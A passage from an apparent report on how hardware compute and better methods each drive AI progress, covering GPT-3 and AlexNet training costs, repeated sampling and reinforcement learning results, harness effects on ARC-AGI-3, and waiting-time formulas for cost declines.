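| About the speed of a PDP-10 | 10^6 | 9.5 billion years |
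| A top supercomputer of the mid-1980s | 10^9 | 9.5 million years |
| One Nvidia H100 | 10^15 | 9.5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 10^18 | 3.5 days |

These times assume that the machines always run at full speed, which they never do in practice. The older machines also had far too little memory, since the parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nobody in the 1980s had 300 billion tokens of text in digital form, either.

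A defender of the programming view can fairly say that hardware only sped up a known kind of procedure. Researchers were already training networks by backpropagation in the 1980s. A 1985 supercomputer would eventually have produced the same 175 billion numbers if it had been given enough memory, the same text and the 2017 network design that GPT-3 uses. On this reading, faster machines only produced the result about ten million years sooner.

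The reply is that nobody in the 1980s could have learned that the procedure worked. People had a way to search for a program, but they didn't have the program itself, and they had no good reason to believe that predicting the next word on a huge scale would lead to a system that could translate, summarise and write simple code. They also lacked the network design, which researchers later found through experiments on much faster machines.

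The slow-run test works badly here because running a small part of the training doesn't provide a small sample of the final result. Completing a thousandth of GPT-3's training on the 1985 machine would take 9,500 years and produce a much weaker model.

Small training runs are the best available substitute. A run of 10^16 FLOP, near the bottom of the range that Gundlach and colleagues used for their curve, would take 116 days on a machine that performs 10^9 operations per second. A laboratory with such a machine could have done several such runs and seen the loss fall along a curve. It could then have estimated the loss at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but it would have had little idea what a model with that loss could do.

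The two sides agree on what the machines did but not on whether a procedure counts as a solution before anyone has seen it succeed. Someone deciding whether to fund a project should assume it doesn't, because no one in 1985 could have used GPT-3 or known that it was worth waiting for.

### AlexNet: an old method on new hardware

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and won by a wide margin. AlexNet was the same kind of network as LeCun's digit reader and also learned by backpropagation. The three trained it for five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games.

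A rough calculation shows why LeCun could not have done this in 1989. AlexNet performs about 700 million multiplications per picture, each followed by an addition, and its training went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. Including the work of adjusting the weights, that is about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. Karpathy counted 64,000 such pairs of operations per picture in the digit reader, so the 1989 workstation ran at about 250,000 FLOP per second. At that rate, training AlexNet would have taken nearly 60,000 years.

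Data and methods had changed as well as hardware. The 1.2 million labelled photographs AlexNet was trained on did not exist in 1989. AlexNet also used dropout and a simpler formula for each artificial neuron, both of which Karpathy later added to the digit reader. Still, LeCun writes that available hardware and software have greatly influenced progress in neural networks, and AlexNet is a clear example.

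Later methods needed much less compute to get the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that a 2019 network could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much calculation per pass.

They argue that such figures understate what methods contribute, because the measurement starts only after somebody has succeeded. AlexNet probably needed far less compute than a scaled-up version of earlier programs would have, but nobody ran that comparison. Their example is DQN, an earlier program that learned to play Atari games. Scaling it up to play Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, or more. Without the better method, a problem that researchers solved in 2016 might still have been out of reach.

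### The bitter lesson and a reply

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on programs that learn by trial and error, drew a general conclusion from cases like these in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In a passage that *GATE* quotes, he writes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into programs because it helps in the short term, but that simpler methods that can use more computation eventually overtake those programs.

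The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that networks like AlexNet contain human knowledge. Their designers knew that a cat looks much the same in any part of a picture, and built this in so that the network wouldn't have to learn it separately for every position. Brooks thought that a fair comparison should count everything that went into a solution, including human ingenuity.

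Two results suggest that which of them is right about built-in knowledge depends on scale. Karpathy also tried a vision transformer, a newer kind of network with less knowledge about pictures built in. With about the same size and compute as the digit reader, he couldn't get it to match the older design. But for a leading system on ImageNet, *GATE* uses a large vision transformer trained with 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 9,000 times as much as AlexNet. Built-in knowledge seems to help less as compute and data become more plentiful.

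Sutton's lesson is less useful to someone with a deadline. If a company needs a working product in two years, the long-run gains Sutton describes may come too late, and building in its engineers' knowledge may be cheaper. *GATE* also qualifies the lesson by noting that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.

### Searching without any insight: simulated evolution

At the extreme, people could leave out nearly all their own knowledge and let a computer repeat evolution. The computer would simulate a large population of animals, copy the successful ones with random changes, and continue until something intelligent appeared. Evolution produced human intelligence, so this kind of search can succeed in principle.

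Estimates of the cost range from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain where both come from. The lower figure, from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, counts the activity of nervous systems. It takes 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, 10^21 animals alive at any time, and 10^4 FLOP per second for an average animal, about as much as a tiny worm:

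10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Ege Erdil got the higher figure by calculating how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could power at the theoretical limit of efficiency. It is meant as an upper bound, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

The figure of 10^45 is also hard to reproduce. The Earth receives about 5 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, or 5 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules or so in theory, so that much sunlight could power more than 10^54 bit operations. Even if one FLOP took a million bit operations, the bound would be over 10^48 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt use less efficient conversions and get 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40, but their estimates start from the same sunlight and raise the same doubt. The best single figure is therefore 10^41, an estimate of what nervous systems computed.

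The evolutionary anchor leaves out the animals' environment. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that natural selection needs a complex environment, and that simulating one could raise the computation required by many orders of magnitude. One estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt collected for simulating the whole Earth, molecule by molecule, is 10^60 FLOP. Nobody knows how much detail is necessary. We may also have been lucky, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligent life. Ahuja and Schmidt report that allowing for this could raise the estimate by up to another factor of a million.

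However, evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and most of its search was waste from an engineer's point of view. A programmer could select for intelligence directly.

Even 10^41 FLOP is far beyond any foreseeable machine. A million H100s would need about three trillion years to perform that many. *GATE* estimates that chips of the present type, at their physical limit of efficiency and using 1% of all the energy the Earth gives off, could perform 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year, so they would need 500 years.

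Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^17 times less computation than this estimate for evolution. Much of the difference comes from better methods, since backpropagation calculates which way to change each parameter, while evolution tries random changes. But the ratio doesn't measure how much better engineers are than evolution. GPT-3 is not a human-level mind, and it learned from text written by people, who evolved and then spent thousands of years recording what they know.

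### Better methods that need large computers

The effects of compute and methods would be easier to judge if they were separate. Hernandez and Brown treated them as separate when they estimated growth in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used by the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold and methods became about 25 times more efficient, so they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. This estimate assumes that the efficiency gain measured on AlexNet also applies to much larger runs, and Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work speculative.

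Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains are the same at every scale. They trained small language models, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design called an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7.

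They then compared the LSTM with the transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT-3, at several sizes. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. At a loss of 4.4, which takes larger training runs, it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because the two designs have different exponents. If the reducible loss of the old design falls as C^(−a) and that of the new one as C^(−b), with b larger than a, then the factor by which the new design saves compute grows in proportion to

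C^(1 − a/b).

By their figures, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 3.7 for every hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The improvements made to transformers after 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

Developers also changed how they divide compute between larger networks and more text. Advice from 2020 put more weight on larger networks. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing both equally, which saves more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to a typical large training run of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The move to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, and the new division of compute a factor of 3.7. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain.

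The growth from 7.9 to 29 was measured, but the 3,360 is extrapolated. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many, so a small error in an exponent would change the total a great deal. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 103 published transformers with 127 other models and credited the transformer with a factor of only about 7, or 20% of all gains from methods over nine years. That estimate is a single number for all sizes, so it can't show whether the transformer's advantage grows with size. Ho and colleagues add that the estimate may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

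If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the benefit of a new method depends on how much compute is used for training. At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress in methods between 2012 and 2023 may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to a decade of hardware improvement. For a company training at the largest scale, the reduction was a factor of thousands. A small laboratory therefore can't assume that the efficiency gains it reads about will apply to its own models.

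Limited compute also makes such methods harder to discover. In the current version of their paper, which covers work up to September 2026, Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important improvement may look modest in a small test, and that some methods might even make small models worse. For example, a hypothetical new method could need twice as much compute as the old one at 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency could grow 3.7-fold with every hundredfold increase in scale. It would then be 1.9 times as efficient as the old method at 10^20 FLOP and 6.8 times as efficient at 10^22.

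A researcher with one H100 can run the 10^18 FLOP test in 17 minutes and the 10^20 FLOP test in 28 hours, so she will probably try both and keep the method. On a machine 100 times slower, the smaller test takes 28 hours and the larger one nearly four months, so few people would start the larger test after seeing the result of the smaller one.

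## Judging what longer running adds to a trained model

Running a trained digit reader for longer doesn't correct its mistakes. But extra computation can change a language model's answers, because language models write long texts and usually choose each token partly at random. To use the extra computation, developers either let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or run it many times on the same problem and look for a good answer among the results.

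A chain of reasoning is serial because each token builds on the earlier ones. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering can perform up to 100,000 steps in a row. At 50 tokens per second, a chain of 64,000 tokens takes 21 minutes, and extra chips do little to shorten it. Repeated attempts can run in parallel, so a thousand chips can give the model a thousand chances in the time of one. Longer reasoning can make each attempt more likely to succeed, but repetition does not.

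### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, twice in a row with probability (1 − p)², and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| p | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
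|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A computer 1,000 times faster can make 10,000 attempts in the time that ten used to take. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.0001, this raises the chance of at least one success from 0.1% to 63%. If p is zero, the extra attempts don't help. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so at $1 per attempt, a solution costs about $10,000 when p is 0.0001.

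p is rarely exactly zero, because a language model normally gives every token some probability. With unlimited attempts it would eventually solve everything, but so would a program that typed at random. If an answer takes 100 tokens and the program picks each from a vocabulary of 100,000, p is 10^−500, and even Bremermann's planet-sized computer would have no realistic chance. The strict definition of a new capability allows the old system unlimited time, so almost no improvement to a language model would qualify. A more useful test for a buyer is whether p is large enough for the number of attempts they can afford.

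*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this by giving models of that time up to 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% within 10,000. If p had been 0.0002 on every problem, the formula would have given 86%. The much lower figure means that 10,000 attempts were enough for some problems, but p was extremely small or zero on most of the others. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of these programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

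On a set of real software faults, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed slightly more faults than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, at about a fifth of the cost.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

If p is 0.0001, 10,000 attempts will typically produce one right answer and 9,999 wrong ones. A program that can check answers will find the right one. Programming tasks often come with tests, and proof checkers can confirm a mathematical proof written in a formal language. No such program exists for a legal opinion or a business plan, so somebody has to choose among thousands of candidates.

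Brown and colleagues tested how well automatic methods choose among a model's answers when they can't check which are right. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.44% within 10,000. The researchers then tried choosing the most common answer, the answer that a second model scored highest, and a combination of the two. The same hundredfold increase in computation raised the best result only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting fails on problems the model rarely solves because the wrong answers outnumber the right ones.

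An unreliable checker causes a similar problem. If it accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, then out of 10,000 attempts it would accept about ten wrong answers along with the one right answer. A checker's rate of accepting wrong answers therefore has to be well below p, which is harder to achieve on harder problems because p is smaller. Real tests are often unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software faults had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the organisers had listed as correct.

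### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers can also reduce the number of attempts needed by training the model further. In reinforcement learning with automatic checking, a model makes several attempts at each training problem and a program marks them. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. If this raises p from 0.01 to 0.5, a success takes two attempts on average instead of 100, which saves the user as much time as a 50-fold speed-up. If it raises p from zero, the model has gained a new capability.

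Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for evidence that reinforcement learning gives models new capabilities. They compared base models with the same models after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per problem and sometimes more. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

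The base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it had rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more likely to use reasoning it can already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, did increase the share of problems solved, however many attempts the model was given.

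One possible reason is that the training procedure often makes only eight attempts at each problem. If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.0001, all eight fail 99.9% of the time. They then all get the same score, and the procedure has no success to reinforce. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on such problems even if it continues for longer.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so it could solve fewer problems overall. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the share solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on harder tests. However, 256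 failures don't prove that the base model had no chance of solving a problem. If its chance of success on each attempt were 0.001, it would still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Chance could therefore account for some of the apparent gains, and Chen and colleagues analysed this sampling noise separately.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence of a new ability. They turned an old puzzle game into a programming language that no model had seen. A model with 4 billion parameters failed every puzzle in one family, with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved every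 test puzzle in the family.

This method depends on a useful measure of partial success. In further tests with simulated bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and combinations of familiar problems, but did badly when they needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 method that runs reinforcement learning for longer, as extending a model's abilities on puzzles where its base model did poorly.

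Results from 2026 are still mixed. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested models that write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of 300 problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found a smaller rise on school mathematics, from 94.5% to 96.9%, also within 256 attempts. They still think the training only made existing knowledge easier to use, because measurements inside the model showed no improvement in recognising mistakes.

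The result may depend on the model's size and earlier training. On a mathematics contest, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a base model with 7 billion parameters caught up with its trained version, while one with 32 billion never did. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning made success more reliable, but it increased the share of problems solved within 32 attempts only if the model had not already studied worked solutions to the same questions.

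Some of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from models finishing their answers within the token limit more often. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long chains of reasoning. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, 82% of the change in scores came from how often the model finished within the limit. Yang then selected problems on which the trained models had an advantage at 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the starting models scored 44% on these problems and the trained ones 68%, but with 64,000 tokens the starting models reached 80%. On these problems, letting the starting models run longer could have replaced the extra training.

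Yang found that problems only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points to the scores. Of 144 such physics problems, 3.5% held up when Yang tested them again or read the solutions. But each model had only eight attempts per problem, and the main physics set left out problems that one base model never solved, which limited how much new ability the comparison could show.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 55 million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13. Yue and colleagues could fairly say that the model already knew every step, but its users could also fairly call the result a new ability, since 55 million attempts would be impractical. If a model never succeeds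 within a practical number of attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning on that problem probably won't help, though partial credit, practice on easier problems or a stronger teacher might.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of longer running, because solutions are rare but a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose important and difficult problems. The model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and gets one attempt, limited to $300 of computation and 72 hours.

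OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
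| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 did not need repeated attempts. For 548 and 571, if each attempt has about a one-in-three chance of success, a single attempt fails two times out of three, but ten attempts produce at least one solution 98% of the time. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. With about three failures each, this is weak evidence about any one problem. But if the average success rate had been even 1.7%, 172 attempts would have produced at least one solution 95% of the time.

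In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000 under the test's fixed budget. Across all attempts, the cost per solution was at least $44,000. They write that "spending more finds more", but the extra solutions were expensive. The comparison is rough because the set-ups varied and some of the money went on solving the same problems again.

Requiring a checkable proof also adds to the cost. An earlier OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, which later took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean. The budget may therefore run out after a model has found the right argument but before it has written the argument in Lean.

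By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Astra's failures therefore showed what one model could do at those budgets, but were a poor guide to what AI could do two months later.

### The same model with different software

Changing the software around a model can help more than running it longer. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and goals for themselves. A model plays them through a harness, which is software that shows it each position, carries out its moves and manages its memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

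ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses a standard harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives the score and cost at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
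|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The second harness at its lowest setting beat the first at its highest, and cost less. This improvement didn't come from faster chips. Presumably the model wasted less effort rediscovering things. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported a similar gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company turned on the same two features.

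Both columns use the same model parameters, but changing the harness makes it a different program. ARC Prize prefers to compare companies' models with the standard harness, so that all are tested the same way. Someone judging feasibility should also try the harness that suits the model best. Otherwise they may blame a lack of computing power for a failure that better memory management would fix.

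### Where the returns level off

Longer reasoning usually brings smaller and smaller gains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically approach a ceiling as thinking time increases. With the standard harness, Astra gained 16.2 points between medium and high effort, then 4.5 and 3.4 points from the next two increases in effort.

Gains from repeated attempts level off much sooner without a checker. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, choosing among answers by voting or scoring stopped improving results at around 100 attempts. With a checker, several models gained a roughly constant number of percentage points each time the number of attempts rose tenfold. As in chess and weather forecasting, each further gain of the same size required multiplying the amount of computation.

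A larger model may then be a better use of the same compute. Brown and colleagues compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at equal compute. The smaller model solved more of the mathematics problems because it could make more attempts, but the larger model was nearly always the better choice for competition programming.

Before paying for faster hardware, a buyer can test whether longer running helps by running the model 10, 100 and 1,000 times on each problem in a sample whose answers can be checked reliably. If the share of problems solved is still rising at 1,000 attempts, a machine ten times faster will probably solve some more. If the share has levelled off, say at 30%, the buyer needs a better model or better software.

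## Setting a date for practical human-level AI

Practical human-level AI means a system that does human work well enough, within the time the work allows and at a price someone will pay. Setting a date for it starts with finding out which of these is missing. If a company's model drafts good contracts at 1,000 times the price clients will pay, the company can estimate its wait from how fast prices fall. It can't do this if the model drafts bad contracts however much it spends, because it lacks a method for drafting good ones. Faster hardware may help researchers look for that method, but the growth rate of hardware can't be used to predict when they will find it.

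### The wait for a program that already works

Suppose a working program costs s times too much, and its cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it costs s / g^t times too much. That reaches 1 when

t = log s / log g.

If s = 1,000 and the only gain is cheaper hardware, which cuts the price of compute by a factor of 1.4 each year, the wait is log 1,000 / log 1.4, or about 20 years. If programmers also cut the compute needed for the same work to a third each year, the two gains multiply, so g is 4.2 and the wait is just under 5 years.

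The factor of 1.4 is only an illustration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives about 1.3 for recent hardware, and at that rate the thousandfold gain takes 26 years. Lowering g from 1.4 to 1.3 adds six years because the wait is very sensitive to g when g is close to 1.

The formula also assumes that g stays constant. Suppose prices fall fivefold a year for two years, then methods stop improving and only hardware lowers prices, by a factor of 1.3 a year. The first two years reduce s from 1,000 to 40, and the remaining factor of 40 takes another 14 years. The total wait is 16 years, compared with 4.3 years if the fivefold rate had continued.

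An easy mistake in calculating s is to include costs that don't fall. Suppose a model drafts a report with $1,000 of computation, a person spends $20 worth of time checking it, and the client will pay $50. The cost of computation has to fall to $30, so s is about 33. If the check costs $60, no fall in the price of computation will be enough.

The date when a model becomes fast enough for a job has to be calculated separately from the date when it becomes cheap enough. If a job takes the model 40 hours and costs $5,000, but the client wants it done in 8 hours for $500, a fivefold yearly fall in price will bring the cost down to $500 in 1.4 years. If the speed of a single run improves by a factor of only 1.4 a year, the running time won't fall to 8 hours for 4.8 years, so the model won't meet both requirements until then.

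### How fast training has become more efficient

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They estimate that hardware, improving at the traditional rate of Moore's law, gave another factor of 11 over those seven years. Multiplied together, the two gains come to 484, so a training run that was 484 times too expensive in 2012 would have become affordable in 2019.

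The dollar cost of training can fall much faster than the computation required. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest to train a more accurate image classifier cheaply, where the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. They found that better methods had reduced the compute needed for that accuracy only tenfold. Cheaper cloud services, better chips and keeping the chips busier can also lower the cost.

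*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance was falling by a factor of about three each year. Most newer estimates of this rate are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

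C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one method throughout. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their averages this is

e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9,

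or about six times a year.

The exponent makes this estimate very sensitive to k. The three generations gave values of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20, and the resulting yearly gains, including their margins of error, range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. For s = 1,000, a sixfold yearly gain means a wait of 3.9 years, but the range allows anything from under two years to never. Ho and colleagues distrust the generation that gave the highest figures, though they had no strong reason to exclude it. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives an even higher estimate, a 16- to 60-fold yearly gain by its method, though its author settles on 20-fold after weighing other evidence.

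### Effective compute depends on spending

Forecasters often combine the gains from better methods and larger training runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the compute used in notable training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. Multiplying this by the threefold gain from methods gives a 13.5-fold yearly increase in effective compute. An informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic adds another factor of three for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and software tools.

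At 13.5 times a year, a thousandfold increase takes 2.7 years. But developers have to pay for most of the growth in raw compute. If chips give 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, the remaining factor of about 3.5 has to come from buying more chips or running them longer. Over 2.7 years, the cost of the largest training run would rise about 27-fold.

Companies have been willing to pay so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $2.5 trillion a year, so a forecaster might reasonably doubt that spending will keep growing this fast for long. Without that growth, progress would slow but not stop. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability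 has risen by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods alone, with training compute held fixed, would still add about 0.3.

*GATE* treats effective compute as the main input to AI development and acknowledges two simplifications. It leaves out the supply and quality of data, and it represents the gain from better methods as one number that applies at every scale, although the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale.

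### How fast AI has become cheaper to use

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a model through a whole test. They multiplied the tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and kept the models that offered the best score for the money. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science questions and mathematics. The decline looked similar for software engineering, but that estimate is rough because it uses only 19 models.

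How fast prices fell depended heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, and the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. A thousandfold fall would take two years at the faster rate and 13 at the slower.

Competition also contributed. To exclude its effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of the chips. After they adjusted for the fall in hardware prices, a gain of about threefold a year remained, which they attribute to better methods. Profit margins can shrink only so far, so a ten-year plan should count only the gains from hardware and methods, about fourfold a year together.

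Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers built larger models and let them reason for longer. At a fixed cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Buyers can expect to pay much less next year for a score that some model already reaches, but more for whichever model is then the best.

Estimates from 2026 disagree even more widely. Epoch AI reported in September that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token, adjusted for the models' capability, fell only about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, and didn't fall at all in the last seven of those months. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

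Epoch AI's estimate tracks the lowest price of completing a task to a fixed standard, while Zhu's covers models of all capability levels. In Zhu's data, the lowest token price among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025 fell faster, by a factor of about 2.3 a year. That is still far below Epoch AI's factor of 13, but Epoch AI's estimate goes back to 2023, when prices may have been falling faster.

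Zhu also calculated prices per completed task and could not establish a decline. This is weak evidence that prices stayed level, because the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu says the data cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

The table applies the waiting-time formula to each rate:

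| What becomes cheaper | Factor per year | Wait for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, per unit of compute | 1.3 | 26 years |
| Training to AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 13 years |
| Training a language model, 2024 estimate | 3 | 6.3 years |
| Training to a fixed capability (Ho and colleagues) | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 3.9 years (1.8 years to never) |
| Running a test to a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 | 3 to 4.3 years |
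| Completing a task (Epoch AI) | 13 | 2.7 years |
| Tokens, adjusted for capability (Zhu) | 1.7 (range 1.1 to 2.4) | 14 years (8 to 63 years) |

The three training rows count only better methods, so cheaper hardware would shorten those waits. The estimate of about three for better methods of running models is uncertain. For GPQA Diamond, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Combined with cheaper hardware, that range gives a wait of 3 to 10 years.

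### Choosing the right rate

A model can improve by one of these measures and get worse by another, so a figure chosen only because it is at hand may be misleading.

A change to a network can increase the compute needed to train it while reducing the compute needed to run it. A network with half the parameters, trained on four times as much text, takes twice as much compute to train by the formula C = 6 × N × D. But it takes about half as much to run, because each token passes through half as many parameters. The reason to build such a network is its lower running compute, which can't be seen from its training compute alone.

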